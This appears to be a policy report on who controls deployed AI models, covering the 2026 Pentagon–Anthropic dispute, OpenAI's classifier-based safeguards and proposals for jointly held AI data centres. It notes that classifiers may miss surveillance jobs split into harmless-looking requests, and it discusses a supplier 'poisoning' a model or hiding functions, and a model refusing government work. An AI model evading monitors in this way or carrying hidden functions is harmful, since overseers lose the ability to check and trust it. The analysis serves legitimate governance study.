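A backup abroad avoids the missiles but creates another case of divided custody. Since 2019, Estonia has kept copies of its main government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg, which Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's permission. No Gulf state has such a site yet. Jesse Marks, who runs a research consultancy, told EnterpriseAM that the difficulty is persuading a country to host sensitive work that it can neither see nor own. If the UAE set up such a site, it would be the access-holder and would be asking the host government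 for the kind of trust that American companies now ask of the UAE.

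## What happens when governments and AI companies dispute the terms of access?

In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over the company's ban on using its Claude model for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without a human decision. Anthropic could neither see whether the Pentagon was complying nor switch the model off. The Pentagon blacklisted the company, then took about seven months to stop using Claude. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's demand to allow all lawful uses, but kept control of the software that screens them. Foreign users were more exposed to losing access than the Pentagon was. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to limit their access to its best models, and Anthropic suspended the models.

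### A model its maker could not watch

In June 2024, Anthropic became the first leading AI company to put a model, Claude, on the US government's classified networks. Claude ran in Amazon's cloud for classified work. Many military users reached it through Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, which the software company Palantir operates. Analysts use Maven to review satellite images and drone footage. Claude helped them identify possible targets and write one-page reports for their superiors, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish summary of BBC reporting.

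The Pentagon and its contractors were the custodian, since they held and ran the copies of Claude. Anthropic kept only a contractual right to limit how they used them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public description of this arrangement. From March 2025, national security users had their own version, Claude Gov. An installed copy never changes, and Anthropic cannot shut it down or read its users' prompts. To make any change, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before approving it. Claude Gov records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see them, and the scoring program cannot block a request.

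A penalty does not deter a custodian if nobody can detect its breaches, and Anthropic could learn of a breach only if someone on the Pentagon's side told the company or a journalist. Asking how the Pentagon used Claude was also risky. An Anthropic executive once questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to a software contractor. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, but the Pentagon later listed the question among its reasons for distrusting Anthropic.

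### "All lawful uses"

The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a top-secret clearance, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new platform for AI tools. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses", and Anthropic dropped all but two.

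On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI. On 24 February he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally uses for companies with ties to foreign adversaries, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security.

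Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, but gave the Pentagon up to six months to switch suppliers. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the American military used Claude in the war.

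The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here." Michael had written the risk assessment two days earlier. On 5 March, Amodei (2026) announced in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that Anthropic would sue. He also pointed out that the letter was narrower than Hegseth's public order because it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

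### Should a supplier have a say?

According to a Pentagon statement in Fortune (2026), the dispute was about "one fundamental principle", that the military must be able to use technology for all lawful purposes. In a democracy, Congress and the courts decide what is lawful, and an elected president commands the armed forces. Voters cannot remove a company's managers. A commander also needs to know before an operation whether the software will work, which ambiguous contract terms can leave uncertain. Michael told the California court that Anthropic had said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the company's limits.

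*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that a supplier can cause this uncertainty without intending sabotage. Thayer wrote it for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. Lawfare, which thought the designation unlawful, also accepted that Claude gave rise to concerns about the supplier's reliability.

Anthropic answered that a maker knows how its product fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible, so a use could be lawful and still do great harm. Anthropic said it had never objected to particular military operations. Nor did it have a veto, because the Pentagon could use another supplier, and Anthropic repeatedly offered to help it switch.

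The strength of each argument depends on how easily the Pentagon could replace Claude. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers. But a senior official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) said that rival models were "just behind" in specialised government uses, which would complicate a sudden switch. So in the short term, Anthropic's refusal mattered more than it would have if other suppliers' models had been equally good. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to develop alternatives, but not for it to bar a contractor from using Claude in work unrelated to the military.

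### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add a function or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add a function or otherwise "manipulate" it |
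| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that openly refusing a contract term does not resemble covert sabotage. The government had first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. It later dropped that claim and argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could do the same. Anthropic stood out because it had asked questions and publicly criticised the Pentagon, and she found that the government had unlawfully punished it for its speech. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

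In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court looked at the model instead. Judge Gregory Katsas noted that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that this had more than once stopped it from doing work for government users. Lin's order describes one such case in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic and its partners then arranged suitable access. Katsas held that such training can count as manipulation whatever the motive. He thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

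The two courts could reach opposite results on the designations because the laws differ. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the appeals court accepted as reasonable Lin's finding that Anthropic had no bad motive, but held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. Lin thought the government was retaliating for Anthropic's public statements, while the appeals court thought it was responding to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term. One valid designation is enough to keep Claude out of Pentagon systems and contract work.

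Katsas's point about training is serious. Anthropic can enforce a limit on an installed copy it cannot see only by training the model to refuse, and a model reading one request may be unable to tell whether the request is part of mass surveillance. The Pentagon could avoid the risk of a bad update by keeping a version it had already tested, since installed copies do not change, but its tests might still miss a refusal that occurs only in unusual circumstances.

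But the ruling also matters for companies other than Anthropic. National Law Review points out that a software company could count as a supply chain risk because it can cut off a customer that does not pay. A developer that holds a decryption key or controls licence renewal has the same power. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that a contractor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

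On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

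### What did leaving cost?

The Pentagon's deadline for removing Claude fell in late August. In March its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran to other models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The Marine Corps moved quickly, and one of its colonels told Janes on 20 March that it would not use Claude in Maven. But Air Force Times reported that Palantir would have to replace Claude and rebuild parts of its software. Some Pentagon staff deliberately delayed switching, and developers were frustrated at losing the AI agents they had built to search large amounts of data.

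On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Several people familiar with the matter had told the BBC that the military was still using Claude the week before, for intelligence and for operations against Iran. Both accounts could be true if the military stopped using Claude in the days between.

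Michael gave a narrower answer on 20 November, when CNBC asked him whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. "Not for sort of war activities," he replied, and not for supply-chain work or anything else that Anthropic refuses to allow, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer leaves room for other uses. Anthropic cannot determine whether the Pentagon uses Claude on the classified networks, because it cannot see what runs there.

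The contract was worth at most $100 million a year on average to Anthropic, about 0.7% of the $14 billion in annual revenue that Axios reported in February. The company was much more worried about its other customers. More than a hundred businesses asked what the dispute meant for them, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026.

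Investors seem to have been less alarmed. Anthropic's reported valuation had passed $900 billion by the time of the September ruling, and the company sold shares to the public in November. This does not show that the threat was empty, because Lin had already suspended the broadest measures on 26 March, less than a month after Hegseth announced them.

The dispute has also burdened defence contractors, which have had to certify that they do not use Claude in their government work. It is unclear which uses the ban covers. National Law Review gives the example of an accounting tool that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports a contract.

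### OpenAI keeps the filter

Hours after Hegseth's order, OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes extracts from the contract. The Pentagon may use the models "for all lawful purposes", but OpenAI says it will not allow them to be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

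OpenAI has more ways to check these limits than Anthropic had. Its models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones. OpenAI runs the safeguards itself and can update them. They include classifiers, programs that can flag forbidden requests. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. If the Pentagon broke the terms, OpenAI could end the contract.

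In its statement, OpenAI does not say whether these employees can read individual requests or whom they could tell about a breach. Classifiers, like the AI inspectors proposed for data centres, may miss a surveillance job split into harmless-looking requests, and they cannot track an answer after it leaves the system.

The published wording leaves other gaps. The contract forbids using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and the Pentagon writes its own policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not weaken it, but the published extracts give a version date only for the directive on autonomous weapons.

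OpenAI also argues that autonomous weapons would need a model on the device. This argument is less reassuring for a weapon with a data link, because a model in a distant data centre could choose a target and send it to the weapon.

The first version ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance, including the use of personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement. But because the ban uses the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", it may not cover information about Americans that the system gathers by accident. Anthropic had warned the Pentagon that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

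Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, which the press obtained and Lin's order quotes. But he was criticising a rival that had just taken his company's place, and OpenAI's control over its safeguards is a real advantage over terms that the supplier cannot check are being followed.

OpenAI's control over its filters also makes the Pentagon's position look inconsistent. The Pentagon had objected that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during an operation, which Anthropic could not do. OpenAI can change its filters while the military is using its models, so under the appeals court's reading of the law, it could also be a supply chain risk. The Pentagon may have cared more about having its principle in the contract, or it may have trusted OpenAI more. Semafor attributes part of Anthropic's trouble to politics, because the company had lobbied against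 a Republican plan to stop states from regulating AI.

| Term | Who can check it | What rests on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon will not use Claude for the two forbidden purposes | The Pentagon and its contractors | Anthropic has to take their word |
| A new version of Claude will do the tasks the Pentagon needs | The Pentagon and the cloud companies, by testing it | Rare refusals or hidden functions that the tests miss |
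| The Pentagon will keep to OpenAI's limits | OpenAI, through its classifiers and cleared staff | What the Pentagon does with the answers |
| The Pentagon has stopped using Claude | The Pentagon and its contractors | The public has to rely on officials and leaks |

### When another government withdraws the model

According to *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026), US officials ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to limit foreign access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic suspended both. After an order like this, a ministry abroad could lose access to a model even if it had kept every term of its contract, because the supplier has to obey its own government.

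In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon was much better protected than a customer that reaches a model over the internet, because it had copies of Claude that the company could not shut off. It declared Anthropic a danger to national security and kept using Claude through months of war. An internet customer can no longer use the model once the supplier suspends its access.

State B in the earlier example would be somewhere between the two. It holds company A's encrypted weights, but the program needs A's permission to keep running. If A's government ordered A to stop renewing that permission, B's ministries would lose the model when the current permission expired. A promise from A to give 90 days' notice would not help if the order took effect at once.

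B can prepare by keeping an open-weight model installed and having its staff practise switching to it. The Pentagon's experience suggests that an unprepared switch can be slow. It missed its six-month deadline for replacing Claude by more than five weeks, even though several American suppliers were competing to provide the replacement and Claude kept working in the meantime.

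## Could rival states jointly hold a frontier data centre or model?

Rival states could split a model's decryption key so that none of them could read the stored weights alone. The data centre itself is harder to protect, because the host country can send soldiers. Researchers have proposed several joint facilities since 2023, but some of the best-known proposals do not settle what happens if a member leaves or seizes the site. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to discuss AI risks and set up a channel for reporting incidents, which is far short of sharing chips or weights.

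### Proposals to build a model together

In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, including researchers from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, propose a partnership without the US or China. Its members would be "bridge powers", mid-sized economies that have skilled researchers and some chips but cannot keep up with the leaders alone. By the group's count, the G7 countries other than the US had computing power equal to 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025, against about 1.08 million in the US. The group expects the cost of a leading cluster of chips to rise from $3 billion in 2025 to about $21 billion in 2028.

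The partners would put their chips in a few core facilities, fewer than there are members, so some members would have to trust machines on another member's territory. The founders would decide whether to license the model, run it centrally or publish it. The blueprint sets no terms for guarding the sites, withdrawing from the partnership or responding to a seizure. Friendly states could perhaps settle these terms later, but rivals would probably want them settled before sending any chips.

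*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) goes further, proposing a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of the work people do. Member countries would ban all other training above a set amount of computation. The US and China could lead the consortium, and its site would be somewhere neutral, such as Singapore, which has strong relations with both. Scientists would work in separate groups on machines cut off from the internet, and the consortium would vet its research before sharing it, even with researchers from member countries. A related proposal, *Taking control* (2023), combines MAGIC with a global cap on computation and also makes the consortium responsible for preventing illegal development elsewhere.

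The MAGIC paper suggested a limit of 10^24 arithmetic operations per training run. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already exceeded it. The paper also has no rules for voting, exit or seizure, although a world monopoly would need them more than an ordinary research partnership.

The research group Forethought sets out the most detailed terms in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which it describes as work in progress. The paper calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite organisation. The nine founders would be the US, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later. The founders would hire one or more companies to build the model and place half of the chips in the US and half in other founding countries. They would encrypt the weights and divide them among themselves, so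 that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. The leaders of all nine countries would also have access to kill switches that shut down the data centres. Both measures are meant to stop the US from taking over the project once it has succeeded.

The voting rules protect the other founders less well than they seem to. The US would hold 52% of the shares, the other eight founders 15% between them, and countries that obey the rules 10%. Later members and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to shares, except that companies would have no votes. A major decision, such as releasing the weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

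With 52%, the US could win every ordinary vote and block every major one. If companies bought the entire 23%, the US would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough for two-thirds alone. The other founders would then depend on the second condition, which requires six of the nine to agree. The draft treaty in Forethought's appendix omits that condition.

### Proposals to restrain without sharing

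Other proposals would leave each state with its own models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared and monitored building. States would have 120 days to move these clusters. A secret training run on 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the banned level.

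Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely for permitted work. No state would gain access to another's model unless the owner agreed. The US and China would form an executive council, each with a veto, and a technical body would coordinate the inspections. The treaty would therefore separate the right to train a model from possession of the chips, without creating a shared asset.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, describes a *mutually trusted data centre*, possibly in a neutral country, that would verify training runs done elsewhere. A developer would record the data, the settings and saved copies of the weights from its run. The centre would repeat a small part of the training, check whether it produced the same weights, and report the result without revealing the model.

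Both sides would need to be confident that the centre would not leak information. Scher and Thiergart suggest more secure chips, limits on how much information can leave, and resident staff with little outside contact. In November 2024 they estimated that building such a centre would take one to six years and might require new chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) says a "mutually verified data center" could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Cankaya's sealed room would serve a similar purpose inside the custodian's own building, without needing a chip that both sides trust.

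| Proposal | Who holds the chips | Who holds the weights | Who may use the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge-power partnership | Members, in a few core facilities | Founders would decide | Members, on terms the founders choose |
| MAGIC | The consortium, at one site | The consortium | Its researchers; members share the benefits |
| Intelsat for AGI | The project, with half of the chips in the US | Founders, in encrypted parts | Members and other countries that obey the rules |
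| MIRI's draft treaty | Their present owners, at monitored sites | Each developer | Each developer and those it admits |
| Mutually trusted data centre | The centre, for checking only | Each developer; the centre sees them during a check | Nobody gains access to another's model |

Under the first three proposals, states would share a model or its benefits, and MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI would also restrict training by everyone else. The other two would only limit or check what each state builds.

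| Proposal | How decisions are made | Who guards the site | If a member leaves or seizes the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge-power partnership | Managers act quickly under members' oversight | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| MAGIC | Unsettled | Security patrols, but no rule on which state supplies them | Unsettled |
| Intelsat for AGI | Votes weighted by shares, with a higher bar for major decisions | Unsettled | Kill switches and divided weights guard against seizure |
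| MIRI's draft treaty | The US and China must agree | Owners, with international inspectors | A leaver gives up its large clusters; force is a last resort |
| Mutually trusted data centre | Both sides must accept the design | Resident staff with little outside contact | A seizure would expose only the material under examination |

### The Baruch Plan and Intelsat

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines. The US, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. Ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan that December,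 but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Security Council never adopted it. Under Baruch's terms, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors while the Americans still had their bombs. It was already working on its own bomb, which it tested in 1949. An earlier American report, by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, had proposed spreading the authority's plants among several countries, so a state that seized the plants on its own soil would have faced rivals with plants of their own.

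Intelsat was much more successful. The US and a group of mostly friendly countries founded it in 1964 to build and own a global communications satellite system. Comsat, the American company that managed it, began with about 61% of the ownership. The other members accepted this partly because the terms were temporary, and permanent terms that reduced American control took effect in 1973. Members also earned a return on their investment and gained a service that few could have built alone. Intelsat remained an intergovernmental organisation until 2001, when it became a private company. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) concludes that Intelsat brought major benefits to both the US and its allies, compared with the US acting alone. But the Soviet Union stayed out and set up a competing system, so Intelsat is better evidence about allies than about rivals.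 Its most valuable assets were also in orbit, where no host government could send troops to seize them.

### Three states and three key shares

Suppose states X, Y and Z each contribute 100,000 chips and train a model together on all 300,000. The data centre is in X, so X is the custodian. Each state holds one share of the decryption key, and any two shares are enough to recover the key. Y and Z also keep encrypted copies of the weights at home.

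If Z objects to a new use of the model, such as planning cyberattacks, and withholds its share, X and Y can still go ahead because they have two shares. The two-share rule keeps one state from stopping the service, but it also means Z cannot veto uses that the other two support.

The three states could agree that routine work needs approval from two of them and a new kind of use needs approval from all three. Secret sharing can't enforce this distinction, because once X and Y have recovered the key, they can use the weights for anything. A program inside protected chips would have to enforce it, and all three states would have to sign any change to that program.

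X can also shut the model down without the key, by cutting off the electricity. The encrypted copies abroad guard against this. Y and Z have two shares of the key between them, so they can restart the model at home if they have kept enough chips there. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a modest reserve might be enough.

If X and Y collude, they can secretly combine their shares, decrypt a copy of the weights and run it at a hidden site. Z's share is untouched, so Z gets no warning. Requiring all three shares would prevent this, but any one state could then stop the model, and losing a single share would make the weights permanently unreadable.

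The states could instead seal each share in a device that releases it only to an approved machine. This is a weaker safeguard, because each state would keep its own device at home and have plenty of time to break into it. The choice of members may matter more. Z's share gives it little protection if X and Y are close allies, but if they are hostile to each other, each would fear that the other might expose their collusion. Z would also want a way to track the chips that X and Y could use at a hidden site.

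If X, the host state, sends soldiers to seize the building, it still can't decrypt the weights on the disks, because it has only one share of the key. But if the model is running, the chips' memory contains readable weights, and X's engineers can attach any equipment they like to try to read them.

The safeguard is to erase that memory before they can read it. *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (2025) considers a similar problem, in which organisations that distrust each other keep servers in one company's building. It suggests putting each server in a cage with sensors that trigger the processor to clear its memory if someone breaks in. Each organisation could also post an employee beside its server or hire guards. Guards from Y and Z could not hold off X's army, but they could shut the machines down or raise the alarm. The paper leaves the design of the cages to future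 work, so X might find a way past them.

Erasing the weights does not recover the chips. X would have all 300,000, and Y and Z would have only what they had kept in reserve. If each state hosted its own 100,000, as Acheson and Lilienthal's reasoning suggests, X would gain no chips by breaking the agreement and would face rivals with 200,000 between them. However, training across three sites would be slower, and there would be three buildings to guard instead of one.

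Y and Z could also ask for a switch that destroys the chips in X. This would remove much of the reward for seizing them, but X would have to trust Y and Z not to use the switch in an unrelated dispute.

### Leaving lawfully

A state that leaves an agreement openly may be as dangerous to the others as one that breaks it. If Z quit, it would still have its key share, an encrypted copy of the weights and engineers who know how to train such a model. X and Y could encrypt later versions with a new key, but Z could still decrypt its copy if it obtained either state's old share.

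MIRI's draft treaty requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal. In that time, the departing state would have to send its large clusters and chipmaking equipment abroad, into council-approved custody, or make them permanently unusable. A state that was leaving to race ahead would be unlikely to do this willingly, so the treaty relies on the threat of *protective actions*, which include sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes. These are a last resort, and except in emergencies members would first try other measures, such as sanctions. The departing state could still face protective actions after it left.

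Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends only four months' notice. In Finke's scenario, a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would need to be free to respond within that time. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 existing agreements.

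The one-year period gives the remaining members time to disarm a departing member, while the four-month period lets members respond to an outsider. Finke also assumes that members cannot switch off one another's chips and that they comply mainly to protect their reputations. Under those conditions, a state that felt threatened could ignore a long notice period.

MIRI's notes mention stronger barriers to leaving, none of which are in the draft itself. The US and China could install switches in each other's clusters, require several countries to renew the chips' licences, or put important sites in third countries that could confiscate them. A state that makes its own chips could still escape a licensing system by making unrestricted ones again. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) accepts this but expects it to happen slowly enough for others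 to react.

Enforcement against the two leading members, the US and China, is the weakest part of MIRI's draft. The council can respond to a breach by demanding more monitoring, requiring a state to surrender hardware or recommending protective actions. But its decisions need consensus, so either country could apparently block a finding against itself. This is the kind of veto Baruch tried to remove. Any member with credible evidence can also take protective action on its own, but between two nuclear powers that could mean war.

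### Objections to joint control

*The host can seize the site.* To counter an American seizure, Forethought proposes dividing the weights and giving every founder access to the kill switches. This might deny the US the finished model, but the US would still have half the chips and probably the company that built the model. Unless the switches also disabled the chips permanently, the US could train a replacement.

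Proponents also hope to reduce the motive for attack. Forethought proposes giving outsiders that obey the rules cheap access to the models, a share of the profits and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that a militarily strong state that is falling behind in AI may feel pressure to attack while it can. Chips whose rules require that state's signature would give it a lasting say, and so less reason to attack. But this would work only if the state believed that the others would still be bound after they became stronger.

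*Joint training spreads know-how.* The MAGIC proposal would limit this by dividing the work among separate groups and requiring scientists to sign secrecy and non-compete agreements. It would also let many countries join the ban on training outside MAGIC while admitting far fewer to the most advanced research. These measures might stop a scientist from moving to a private company, but they would do little if a member government left and asked its own scientists to continue the work at home.

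Know-how also weakens safeguards that depend on counting chips. MIRI's draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 90,000 chips today would need 10,000 in two years. MIRI would therefore ban some research as well as large training runs. Abecassis and colleagues, by contrast, want members to share findings and build up their own AI industries, and they see the spread of knowledge as one of the main reasons to join.

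*One stolen copy of the model could end the arrangement.* A thief could run it without the chips that the members had divided among themselves. A trillion-weight model fits on about 13 H100s, and MIRI's draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Forethought relies on encryption and very strong security, which could fail. MIRI proposes stopping before anyone has trained a dangerous model, because afterwards governments would have to control its use as well as further training. This is consistent, but it gives up the shared model that the other proposals are meant to produce.

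*Joint control concentrates power.* A single project with a legal monopoly would have no competitor to restrain it, and a council of two could impose its rules on everyone else. MIRI replies that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. It adds that narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several states would reduce the risk of abuse.

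Forethought argues that a coalition is less likely to become a dictatorship than one country, because each member will demand protection against the others. It still lists concentration of power among its main doubts about a joint project compared with well-regulated private companies. It also admits that its choice of founders is unjust to most of the world's population. Because American shareholders would hold 52% of the shares, the other founders' protection depends largely on whether they can really withhold the key.

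### What the US and China have agreed

Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI after President Trump visited China in May 2026. According to Semafor, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the limited aim of working out how to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". The US and China could cooperate on that without giving each other access to their data centres or models.

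In July, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) advised keeping the talks modest, with technical experts exchanging good practice on matters such as cybersecurity and unreliable models. It opposed anything resembling arms control. It also advised keeping export controls and access to American models off the agenda, which would rule out negotiations over a joint data centre.

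The two countries went slightly further when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September. They established a regular dialogue and agreed to create a direct channel for communicating about AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November (American announcement in Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council calls it the AI Dialogue. The two governments' descriptions, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), otherwise match closely.

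Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two countries to notify each other of incidents at most, not to cooperate on technology or agree on comprehensive rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that a notification might be triggered by an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

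MIRI's draft includes a hypothetical six-stage path to its treaty. The second stage includes a secure channel between American and Chinese officials, and negotiations over moving chips into monitored sites begin in the third.
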